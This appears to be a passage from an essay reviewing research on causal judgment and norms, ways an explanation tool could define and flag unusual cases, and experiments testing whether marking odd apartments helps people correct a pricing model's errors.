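Norms can also be about what people should do. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested this with a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. Participants mostly agreed that Professor Smith had caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant had. *The good, the bad, and the timely* points out that the two actions were equally typical, so their frequency cannot explain the difference.

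Participants may only have meant that Professor Smith was to blame. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) tested this with two stories in which blame made little sense. Its 3,422 participants each read 11 stories, but only these two were about this question.

In one story, a hospital patient could receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both signed a form. The pharmacist signed after checking the stock. The doctor also signed, although hospital policy forbade using the drug for this problem. The patient recovered, so there was nothing to blame anyone for. In the other story, a machine short-circuited because a black wire and a red wire touched the battery at once. Only the black wire was supposed to touch it.

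Each participant rated one statement per story, such as "The attending doctor's decision caused the patient's recovery", from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The table also includes the pen story, which used a similar scale.

| Story | Cause that broke a norm | Average rating | Cause that followed the norm | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing pens | Professor | 5.2 | Assistant | 2.8 |
| Patient's recovery | Doctor | 3.9 | Pharmacist | 2.5 |
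| Short circuit | Red wire | 4.9 | Black wire | 2.7 |

The differences are large, but the doctor's average is just below the middle of the scale. People found the doctor a better candidate than the pharmacist without clearly agreeing that the doctor caused the recovery.

Of the participants, 327 were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. Hitchcock and Knobe report that this group answered in the same way, with averages of 5.3 and 3.5 in both stories. The averages for the hospital story are probably a copying error, because the test statistic given with them is too small for such a large gap.

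### When people choose the normal cause

People sometimes give an unusual event less credit for an outcome than a normal one. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* describes experiments by Icard, Kominsky and Knobe in which an event was abnormal because it was rare or because it broke a norm. People gave the abnormal event more credit when the outcome needed both events, but gave the normal event more credit when either would have been enough.

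Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, describe a model that can reproduce this reversal. It assumes that people imagine many versions of what might have happened, in which common events occur often and rare ones seldom. They then judge a cause by its correlation with the outcome across these versions. Suppose that lightning strikes in 10 percent of the imagined versions and the other condition holds in 90 percent, independently of the lightning. If we leave out a setting that keeps the imagined versions close to what really happened, the correlations with fire are:

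| What starts the fire | Lightning | The other condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning and dry leaves together | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Either lightning or a campfire | 0.10 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the leaves are nearly always dry, so whether there is a fire depends almost entirely on lightning. In the second, there is usually a campfire anyway, so lightning seldom makes a difference.

A tool that always picked the rarest feature would therefore sometimes go against people's judgment. Suppose a bank rejects anyone who has high debts or a recent bankruptcy, and high debts are more common. These findings suggest that if an applicant had both, people would name the debts as the cause of the rejection.

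### Rival accounts of the effect

Hitchcock and Knobe think norms affect causal judgments by guiding people's imagination. An abnormal event makes people imagine a more normal one in its place, and they call the event a cause if the outcome would then have been different. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* describes a similar theory by Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock, in which people find it easier to imagine that an arsonist didn't light a match than that the air had no oxygen.

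Hitchcock and Knobe argue that this habit helps people find the right thing to change. They imagine a journal reviewer who rejects a paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The author could avoid "and" in future, but finding another reviewer makes more sense, since few others would object. If this is right, marking abnormal conditions could also help the many users who want to know what to do next.

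*Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) describes three competing accounts. On the pragmatic account, "cause" has two meanings, and people asked whether Professor Smith caused the problem may answer whether he is accountable for it. On the responsibility account, the everyday concept of a cause already includes responsibility. On the bias account, people want to blame whoever broke the rule, so they exaggerate that person's part in the outcome to justify the blame. The short circuit is hard for all three accounts to explain, because people don't hold a wire responsible.

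Güver and Kneer tested these accounts in five experiments with 2,688 participants, using rules that had nothing to do with the harm. One of their examples of a silly rule bans rollerblading on a footpath in a grey shirt. If a skater breaks this rule and hits a pedestrian, the shirt plays no part in the collision. Participants still saw people who broke such rules as more of a cause. Güver and Kneer conclude that the effect comes from a bias towards blame, although they accept that the pragmatic account could also explain it.

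I do not think the grey shirt example refutes Hitchcock and Knobe. A skater in a grey shirt could have obeyed the rule by staying off the footpath, which would have prevented the collision. The evidence for the bias account is also mixed. *Causation, Norm Violation, and Culpable Control* (Alicke, Rose and Bloom, 2011) is one of the papers behind it, and Cova and colleagues failed to replicate that paper's effect in 2018.

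The dispute matters to tool makers because, if the effect comes from blame, a tool that marks an irrelevant breach of a rule, such as a late loan application, may lead people to think the breach affected the decision.

### FINCH's claim about the social sciences

Kleinau and colleagues write that social scientists also see what is unusual about a case as "the most important information in an explanation". They cite Miller's survey, but it does not support so strong a claim.

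Miller calls abnormality a key criterion for selecting explanations and says people mostly ask for explanations of things they find abnormal. But he describes the contrast between fact and foil as "the primary way" people select explanations. He also writes that other features of causes, including intention, have proved "more important than abnormality". In a study by Hilton and colleagues, participants who read about an accident on an icy road rated the explanation highest if someone had deliberately sprayed the road with water, lower if someone had spilled water by accident, and lowest if the water came from a storm. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues told people about a man who got home too late to save his wife. Participants mostly wished he had not decided to stop at a bar, whether or not he usually stopped there.

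Abnormality and contrast are closely connected when the foil is the normal case, because whatever is unusual then separates fact from foil. Kleinau and colleagues could use this connection in reply, since Hilton and Slugoski treat an abnormal condition as combining the two. With other foils, the difference may be an ordinary feature. Suppose a buyer compares two one-bedroom apartments that both have three bathrooms, and one costs more because it is larger. The best explanation is the difference in area, even if both areas are ordinary. The survey therefore supports the weaker claim that unusual conditions are among the main things people look for in an explanation.

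The research also differs from what FINCH's experts asked for, because it is about unusual causes and the experts wanted to know what was unusual about a case. Having only one bedroom is part of what makes the three-bathroom apartment odd, but it has no effect on the predicted price because the model does not use the number of bedrooms. Pointing it out would not explain the prediction, but it would help the estate agent decide whether to trust it.

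### Five meanings of "unusual"

A tool could mean at least five things by "unusual". To compare them, suppose it has data on 1,000 apartments, with these invented numbers:

| | 1 bathroom | 2 bathrooms | 3 bathrooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom | 480 | 19 | 1 | 500 |
| 2 bedrooms | 170 | 125 | 5 | 300 |
| 3 bedrooms | 20 | 86 | 94 | 200 |
| Total | 670 | 230 | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose also that most one-bedroom apartments have 600 to 800 square feet and that few apartments with three bedrooms or three bathrooms have less than 1,200. Suppose the tool marks anything that appears in fewer than 5 percent of the apartments it compares.

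A **rare value** is a value of a single feature that few cases share. The three-bathroom apartment has no rare values, because half of all apartments have one bedroom, a tenth have three bathrooms, and an area of 726 square feet is common. A looser threshold would mark the three bathrooms as rare, but it would also mark them in the 94 family apartments where three bathrooms are normal.

This apartment does have a **rare combination of ordinary values**. If bedrooms and bathrooms were unrelated, about 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 apartments would have one bedroom and three bathrooms, but only one does. With many features, nearly every apartment has some combination that no other has, so it is useful to compare the actual number with the expected one. Users may find marked combinations natural to think about, because Konuk and colleagues found that people can judge a combination of events as a cause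 in its own right, without simply adding up their judgments of each event.

A **departure from the case's own subgroup** depends on which subgroup the tool uses. Among one-bedroom apartments, this one has an ordinary area but unusually many bathrooms. Among three-bathroom apartments, its bathroom count is normal by definition, but its single bedroom and small area stand out.

An **unusual pattern of contributions** is a set of attributions that few other cases have. When the baseline is the ordinary apartment, few apartments have both a contribution of +$700,000 for bathrooms and a negative one for area, as this one does, because most apartments with three bathrooms are large. The tool would therefore mark this apartment because it has many bathrooms in a small space. Signed contributions alone cannot show that one bedroom and three bathrooms is an odd combination, because the model has no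 term for bedrooms. An apartment with three bedrooms and the same area and number of bathrooms would get the same contributions.

SHAP's original conditional version would not solve this. It would probably give the single bedroom a negative contribution, but it would also do so for many ordinary one-bedroom apartments. To find the odd combination, a tool has to use the data, including features the model does not use.

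An **unusually large model error** is a big gap between the prediction and the true outcome. Nobody can calculate this gap for the three-bathroom apartment, which was never sold, or for any other new case whose outcome is unknown. A tool can instead check the model's errors on similar past cases. On Titanic passenger data, FINCH showed that its model underestimated the survival of first-class women aged about 30.

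These meanings of "unusual" often lead to different conclusions. The table compares the three-bathroom apartment with two others. One is identical except that it has three bedrooms, and the other is the two-bedroom practice example that sold for $649,000.

| Is this unusual? | 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | 3 bedrooms, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | 2 bedrooms, 1 bathroom, 800 sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
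| Any single value | no | no | no |
| Combination of bedrooms and bathrooms | yes | no | no |
| Area, for its number of bedrooms | no | yes | no |
| Pattern of contributions | yes | yes | no |
| Size of the model's error | unknown | unknown | possibly |

The last apartment looks ordinary in every other respect, but its predicted price of $890,000 was $241,000, or 37 percent, above the sale price. An estate agent who assumed the prediction was reliable because nothing was marked would be badly wrong.

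### Choosing the norm

Choosing a norm is much like choosing a foil, because both choices determine which differences stand out. Hilton (1991) gives the example of asking why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951. The answer might be that in 1945 the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from the other side's allies. Few people would think of that reason if they were comparing Japan with Germany.

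*Contextual Outlier Interpretation* (Liu, Shin and Hu, 2017) explains an outlier by comparing it with the normal cases closest to it. If those cases form several groups, the method compares the outlier with each group separately. In one of the paper's examples, the normal cases nearest to an odd image are images of the digits 2 and 5. The features that separate it from the 2s may not be the ones that separate it from the 5s, so treating them as one group would make it hard to explain why the image is odd.

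Unlike a foil, a norm does not have to involve a different outcome. The three-bathroom apartment would still be unusual among one-bedroom apartments even if they all had the same predicted price.

Software can measure how common something is, but that can be a poor guide to what people consider normal. A record of who took pens would show that professors did so as regularly as assistants, and only the receptionist's rule sets Professor Smith apart. If most patients in a data set have high blood pressure, a tool that goes by frequency will treat it as normal, although a doctor would not. Frequencies in the data may also differ from those in the world. Kleinau and colleagues trained their diabetes model on data in which half the people had diabetes, so a tool using those data would count having the disease as no more unusual than not having it.

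A feature can also be rare without being wrong. A loan applicant may have an uncommon job or belong to a small minority. If a tool marks this as unusual, the loan officer may mistake the mark for a warning or for the reason behind the score. Tool makers could reduce this risk by naming the norm beside each mark, for example "rare among one-bedroom apartments" or "above the healthy range".

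## Marking outliers and subgroups, and whether it helps

After a tool maker defines "unusual", the software still has to find the cases that fit the definition. Some methods search for odd cases, and others for subgroups in which the model behaves differently or makes more mistakes. The three-bathroom apartment is a hard test for these methods because it combines ordinary values in an odd way, and the model doesn't use one of the two features involved. The example comes from a series of experiments that also measured whether pointing out the oddity helps people.

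### Filtering the data to similar cases

FINCH needs a model, a data set and a case to explain. The user picks a feature, such as the hour of the day in the bicycle data, and FINCH plots the average prediction for each hour across the whole data set. When the user adds another feature, FINCH keeps only the cases whose value for that feature is similar to that of the case being explained, and draws a second curve. For a winter weekend, the second curve might cover all weekends and the third only weekends in winter. FINCH never changes a case's values, so it can't create combinations such as July in winter.

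Exact matches soon run out, so Kleinau and colleagues build each subset from the 5 percent of cases most similar to the current one, with a minimum of 50 cases. They also include every case that is almost identical to the current one. They measure similarity by the straight-line distance between two cases, counting only the features the user has added and scaling them to have equal weight. Two cases are almost identical if this distance is at most 0.1 times the number of features compared. Kleinau and colleagues chose these values by experiment.

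Suppose a user exploring the invented data on 1,000 apartments puts floor area on the horizontal axis and then adds bedrooms. The 500 one-bedroom apartments all match exactly, so they enter the subset. They have 1.04 bathrooms on average, compared with 1.43 in the whole data set, which lowers their average predicted price by about $136,000. A user who saw the curve drop might conclude that the model uses the number of bedrooms, although it doesn't. SHAP's original conditional version can mislead people in the same way.

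Next, the user adds bathrooms. The only apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms is the one under study, so FINCH has to find 49 others. The closest are the 19 with one bedroom and two bathrooms and the five with two bedrooms and three bathrooms. The remaining 25 have two bedrooms and two bathrooms, so half of the apartments chosen as similar to this one are ordinary.

The more unusual a case is, the less its curve describes cases like it. FINCH's heatmaps show how the subset's values are distributed, and a green line marks the current case, so a careful user could see that few of the 50 apartments have three bathrooms. But FINCH smooths the curves of features with many values, and smooths them more when data are scarce, so a curve based on poor matches can look as smooth as any other. Kleinau and colleagues leave the problem of sparse data to future work.

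### Finding regions where a feature acts differently

Regional methods search the whole data set for subgroups in which a feature affects the predictions differently. Suppose a feature raises predictions for half of all cases and lowers them by the same amount for the other half. A partial dependence plot would show a flat line, as if the feature made no difference.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, describe a way to find the two halves. The user supplies a model and data and chooses one feature of interest. REPID draws an ICE curve for each case and subtracts the curve's own average, so that curves with the same shape coincide even if one originally lay higher. It then measures how much the curves in a group differ:

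spread = Σᵢ Σₓ [cᵢ(x) − c̄(x)]²

Here cᵢ(x) is the centred curve of case i at the value x, and c̄(x) is the group's average curve. REPID tries every way of splitting the cases in two by the value of another feature and keeps the split with the smallest total spread. It then repeats the search within each part. The output is a decision tree with an average curve for each final region.

Herbinger and colleagues used REPID to study how age affected the predicted survival of 891 Titanic passengers. The overall curve falls until about age 20 and then levels off. They found that its shape depended mainly on sex, class and fare. For men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival dropped steeply from birth until somewhere between age 20 and 30. For women who travelled in the upper two classes or paid a high fare, it was high at every age. Dividing the passengers into regions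 removed 64 percent of the original spread, so the regional curves still hide more than a third of it.

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to several features at once in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. Their method, GADGET, adds up the spread for all the features of interest before choosing a split, so the user gets one set of regions instead of one per feature. In one test, they trained a neural network on data in which the outcome rose with x₁ when x₃ was above zero and fell equally fast otherwise. The average curve for x₁ was nearly flat, and GADGET correctly split the data at an x₃ of about zero.

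With enough splits, GADGET provably removes all the spread, provided it may split on every feature involved in the interactions. In practice this could produce too many regions for anyone to read, so users have to stop earlier and accept that some differences remain hidden. REPID's decision tree can also change considerably after small changes in the data, and its ICE curves may include impossible cases when features are correlated.

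Neither method would flag the three-bathroom apartment, because the apartment model has no interactions. The centred curves for area are all identical, as are those for bathrooms, so no split can improve on them. That doesn't help the estate agent, whose problem is that the model doesn't treat one-bedroom apartments differently.

### Naming what is abnormal about a case

Contextual outlier interpretation (COIN), the method that Liu and colleagues developed, starts with outliers that another program has already detected. For each one, it goes through five steps:

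1. It finds the normal cases closest to the outlier. In most of the tests, these were the nearest 8 percent.
2. It sorts them into clusters and drops any very small ones.
3. It adds artificial cases around the outlier, so that the outlier's side has about as many cases as the normal side.
4. For each cluster, it fits a linear boundary between the two sides that relies on as few features as possible.
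5. It reads the explanation off the boundaries. The features with the largest weights are the abnormal ones, and the outlier's distance from the boundary shows how abnormal it is, relative to the usual gap between normal cases.

The user gets the abnormal features, an abnormality score, and the clusters used for comparison. For the three-bathroom apartment, the clusters might be small one-bedroom apartments and family apartments, each with its own list of abnormal features. An analyst can also specify which features matter most and in which direction. Spammers on Twitter, for example, tend to have few followers, so an account that stands out for having many gets a lower score.

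Liu and colleagues tested COIN on two artificial data sets in which they knew the abnormal features. In these sets, 97 and 99 percent of the features COIN identified as abnormal were correct, and it found 89 and 90 percent of all the abnormal features. A version of LIME adapted to the task did worse on both measures. They did not know which features were abnormal in the real data, so they added random noise features and counted every original feature as abnormal. This is a weak test because a method can do well just by avoiding the noise. They did not test whether the explanations helped people.

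COIN can't explain an outlier that the detector missed. It also doesn't use the pricing model, so it can't show whether the outlier's unusual values make the predicted price less reliable.

A case can also stand out because of its effect on the model. *Shapley Based Residual Decomposition for Instance Analysis* (Liu and Barnard, 2023) calculates Shapley values for training cases instead of features, dividing each prediction error among those cases. In data on Boston house prices, the method identified a group of cases that researchers already knew to contain truncated values. It takes a lot of computation because the model must be trained on many different subsets. It also requires the true outcome, so it can check past sales but not an apartment that has yet to sell.

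### Searching for subgroups with many errors

Slice discovery looks for subgroups, or slices, on which a model makes more mistakes than usual. It takes a trained model and a set of cases with known outcomes, often images. The algorithm represents each image as a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists, and groups the images by both similarity and error. It returns sets of images without a description of what they have in common, so a person has to work out, for example, that the model misses stop signs in snow.

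In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can correctly identify groups of images on which a model does badly. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 images in which a model was supposed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Four sets came from an algorithm called Domino, four came from another called PlaneSpot, and four were random samples of the model's mistakes. For each set, the students described a group of images on which they thought the model did badly.

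The researchers then collected images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if the accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than the model's accuracy for that object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to judge. The students' descriptions were correct 73 percent of the time with Domino, 49 percent with PlaneSpot and 35 percent with random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant.

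Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct: 60 percent were right, compared with 61 percent for the two algorithms overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the algorithms favor images that the model got wrong. An algorithm might select the photos of giraffes behind fences in which the model failed and leave out those in which it succeeded. The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each set, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' sets.

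Chance can produce convincing subgroups too. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 percent of cases of every kind, and a tool checks 1,000 subgroups of 20 cases each. On average, about 43 subgroups will have an error rate of 25 percent or more by chance. A user who saw only those 43 could probably think of a reason for many of the high error rates. With 200 cases in each subgroup, practically none would reach 25 percent.

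The best protection is to test each suspected subgroup on cases that the tool did not use to find it, because a real weakness will show up again and a chance one usually won't. Some of the students wanted to do something like this by looking up more images to test their descriptions. In *What Did My AI Learn?*, Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues built this kind of check into a tool called AIFinnity. They watched ten data scientists use it to choose an image-captioning model, and they report that the tool let the participants discover and validate a variety of model behaviours.

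### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people correct a model's mistake on an unusual case, and whether a message about the case helps. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of 12 more, the last two of which were unusual. For each of the 12, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. Two groups (248 and 247 people) could see the model's coefficients, and two others (247 and 256) had a black box. Within each pair, one group had the two-feature model and the other had an eight-feature version. A fifth group of 252 had no model.

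All four groups with a model saw the same price for the three-bathroom apartment, rounded to $1.5 million. Participants who could see how the model worked stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. The table shows the results of this comparison for all four experiments. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if seeing how the model worked had no effect.

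| Experiment | People who saw the workings | People who saw a black box | Who corrected the price less | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 495 | 503 | those who saw the workings | F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003 |
| 2: prices divided by ten | 300 | 298 | those who saw the workings | t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001 |
| 3: own estimate first | 402 | 400 | no significant difference | t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847 |
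| 4: no message | 195 | 202 | those who saw the workings | t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001 |
| 4: message about the oddity | 202 | 201 | no significant difference | t(401) = −0.004, p = 0.996 |

The effect in the first experiment was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and limited to the oddest apartment. The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. For this apartment, the four groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price (p = 0.379). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also report that people who saw the model's workings made larger errors about its sale price. The two results are hard to reconcile, because any estimate between the two prices gets closer to the model's price as it gets further from the sale price.

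The group without a model made smaller errors on this apartment than the groups with one, but larger errors on ordinary apartments. The model's price probably anchored the other groups' estimates.

In the third experiment, people instead estimated all 12 prices before they heard about the model, and revised their estimates later. Seeing the model's workings no longer put them at a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the earlier disadvantage. In the first two experiments, the coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment's odd features. People who understood the model could also predict its inflated price, and their guess at that price was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate.

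### A message about the odd combination

The fourth experiment no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. All 800 participants had the two-feature model, and a two-by-two design varied whether they saw the model's workings and whether they got a message about unusual apartments. After five ordinary apartments, they saw the three-bathroom apartment and an even stranger one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. These two appeared in random order, with an ordinary apartment between them.

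The red message above the two odd apartments said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that people should take this into account. People who saw it moved further from the model's price for both the larger apartment (t(791) = −4.72, p < 0.001) and the smaller one (t(795) = −5.00, p < 0.001). Each effect was about a third of a standard deviation.

Among people who got the message, those who saw the workings did as well on the larger apartment as those who did not. On the smaller one, those who saw the workings still corrected the price slightly less, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.101). A difference that is significant in one condition but not in another doesn't prove that the conditions differ. A rough calculation from the published results, assuming similar variation in all groups, suggests that the message reduced the disadvantage of seeing the workings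 for the larger apartment (p ≈ 0.01), but the evidence for the smaller one is weak (p ≈ 0.19).

I think this is the best evidence that marking an unusual case can help, because it compares randomly assigned groups, measures what people did instead of what they liked, and shows an effect for two apartments. It also supports marking rare combinations in particular.

But the experiment tested a single, very simple model on members of the public. An estate agent might notice the three bathrooms without help. Neither odd apartment had a sale price, so we can't tell whether people's estimates became more accurate or only lower. The message also combined information with a request, and some people may have changed their estimates simply because it asked them to.

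The researchers wrote the message knowing that the model's prices for these apartments were far too high, so there were no false alarms. An apartment without the message did not necessarily have a reliable price, either. The ordinary apartment between the two odd ones had no message, but it had sold for $292,000 more than the model predicted.

### False alarms and missed cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect outliers automatically. Such a model would need a threshold for how rare a combination must be to trigger a message. Suppose a tool marks any pair of values that is less than a fifth as common as it would be if the two features were unrelated. In the invented data, this rule marks 45 of the 1,000 apartments for their numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. But the apartments in the experiments had eight features, which form 28 pairs. If each pair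 independently triggered marks at the same rate, about 72 percent of apartments would have at least one mark, and an estate agent would soon stop reading them.

Hospitals already have this problem with other warnings. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At one large hospital, it raised alerts in 18 percent of hospitalisations but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

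Automatic marks can be more selective. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of software that monitors medical AI, reports that the software marked only a small share of scans as outliers. Most of these had real image-quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient, and staff could repeat such a scan before the AI made a mistake. This finding concerns the accuracy of the marks and does not show that they improved doctors' decisions.

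People seem to need help with unusual cases. In an online experiment reported in *Warnings and Endorsements*, participants adjusted an AI's predictions by similar amounts for ordinary cases and outliers, although the outliers needed larger corrections. Participants who saw both kinds ended up 143 to 176 percent further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one.

Explanations alone may not solve the problem of cases unlike an AI's training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) compared people's decisions on such cases with their decisions on familiar ones and found a clear difference. Interactive explanations made the AI seem more useful, but they improved performance only a little and may have magnified people's biases.

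An explanation could make an unfamiliar case look normal. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether predictions were reliable. Adding a prose explanation raised their accuracy from 95 to 98 percent on familiar cases but lowered it from 30 to 15 percent on unfamiliar ones. People may react differently, and GPT-4o almost never recognised an unreliable prediction even without the explanation. Still, the result is a good reason to test explanations separately on unusual cases, since an average over mostly familiar cases would hide the drop in accuracy.

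The wording of a warning probably also matters. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) tested warnings about hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. When an answer contained serious hallucinations, people answered 56 percent of questions correctly with no warning, 69 percent with a standard warning and 81 percent with a warning tailored to the answer. Without hallucinations, all three groups scored between 97 and 100 percent, so the warnings did little harm. These warnings concerned wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs, but the results support naming the odd combination in the apartment message instead of just advising caution.

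A tool that usually gives good warnings creates a further risk when it misses a case. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* distinguishes signals that draw attention to a case from those that tell people how to act. People used to instructions may be unprepared to reason for themselves when the system fails to flag something, while attention signals keep them thinking. The apartment message was closer to an attention signal because it did not indicate whether the price was too high or too low. To find out whether people come to rely on such messages, researchers would have to leave some odd apartments unmarked and put the message on some ordinary ones.
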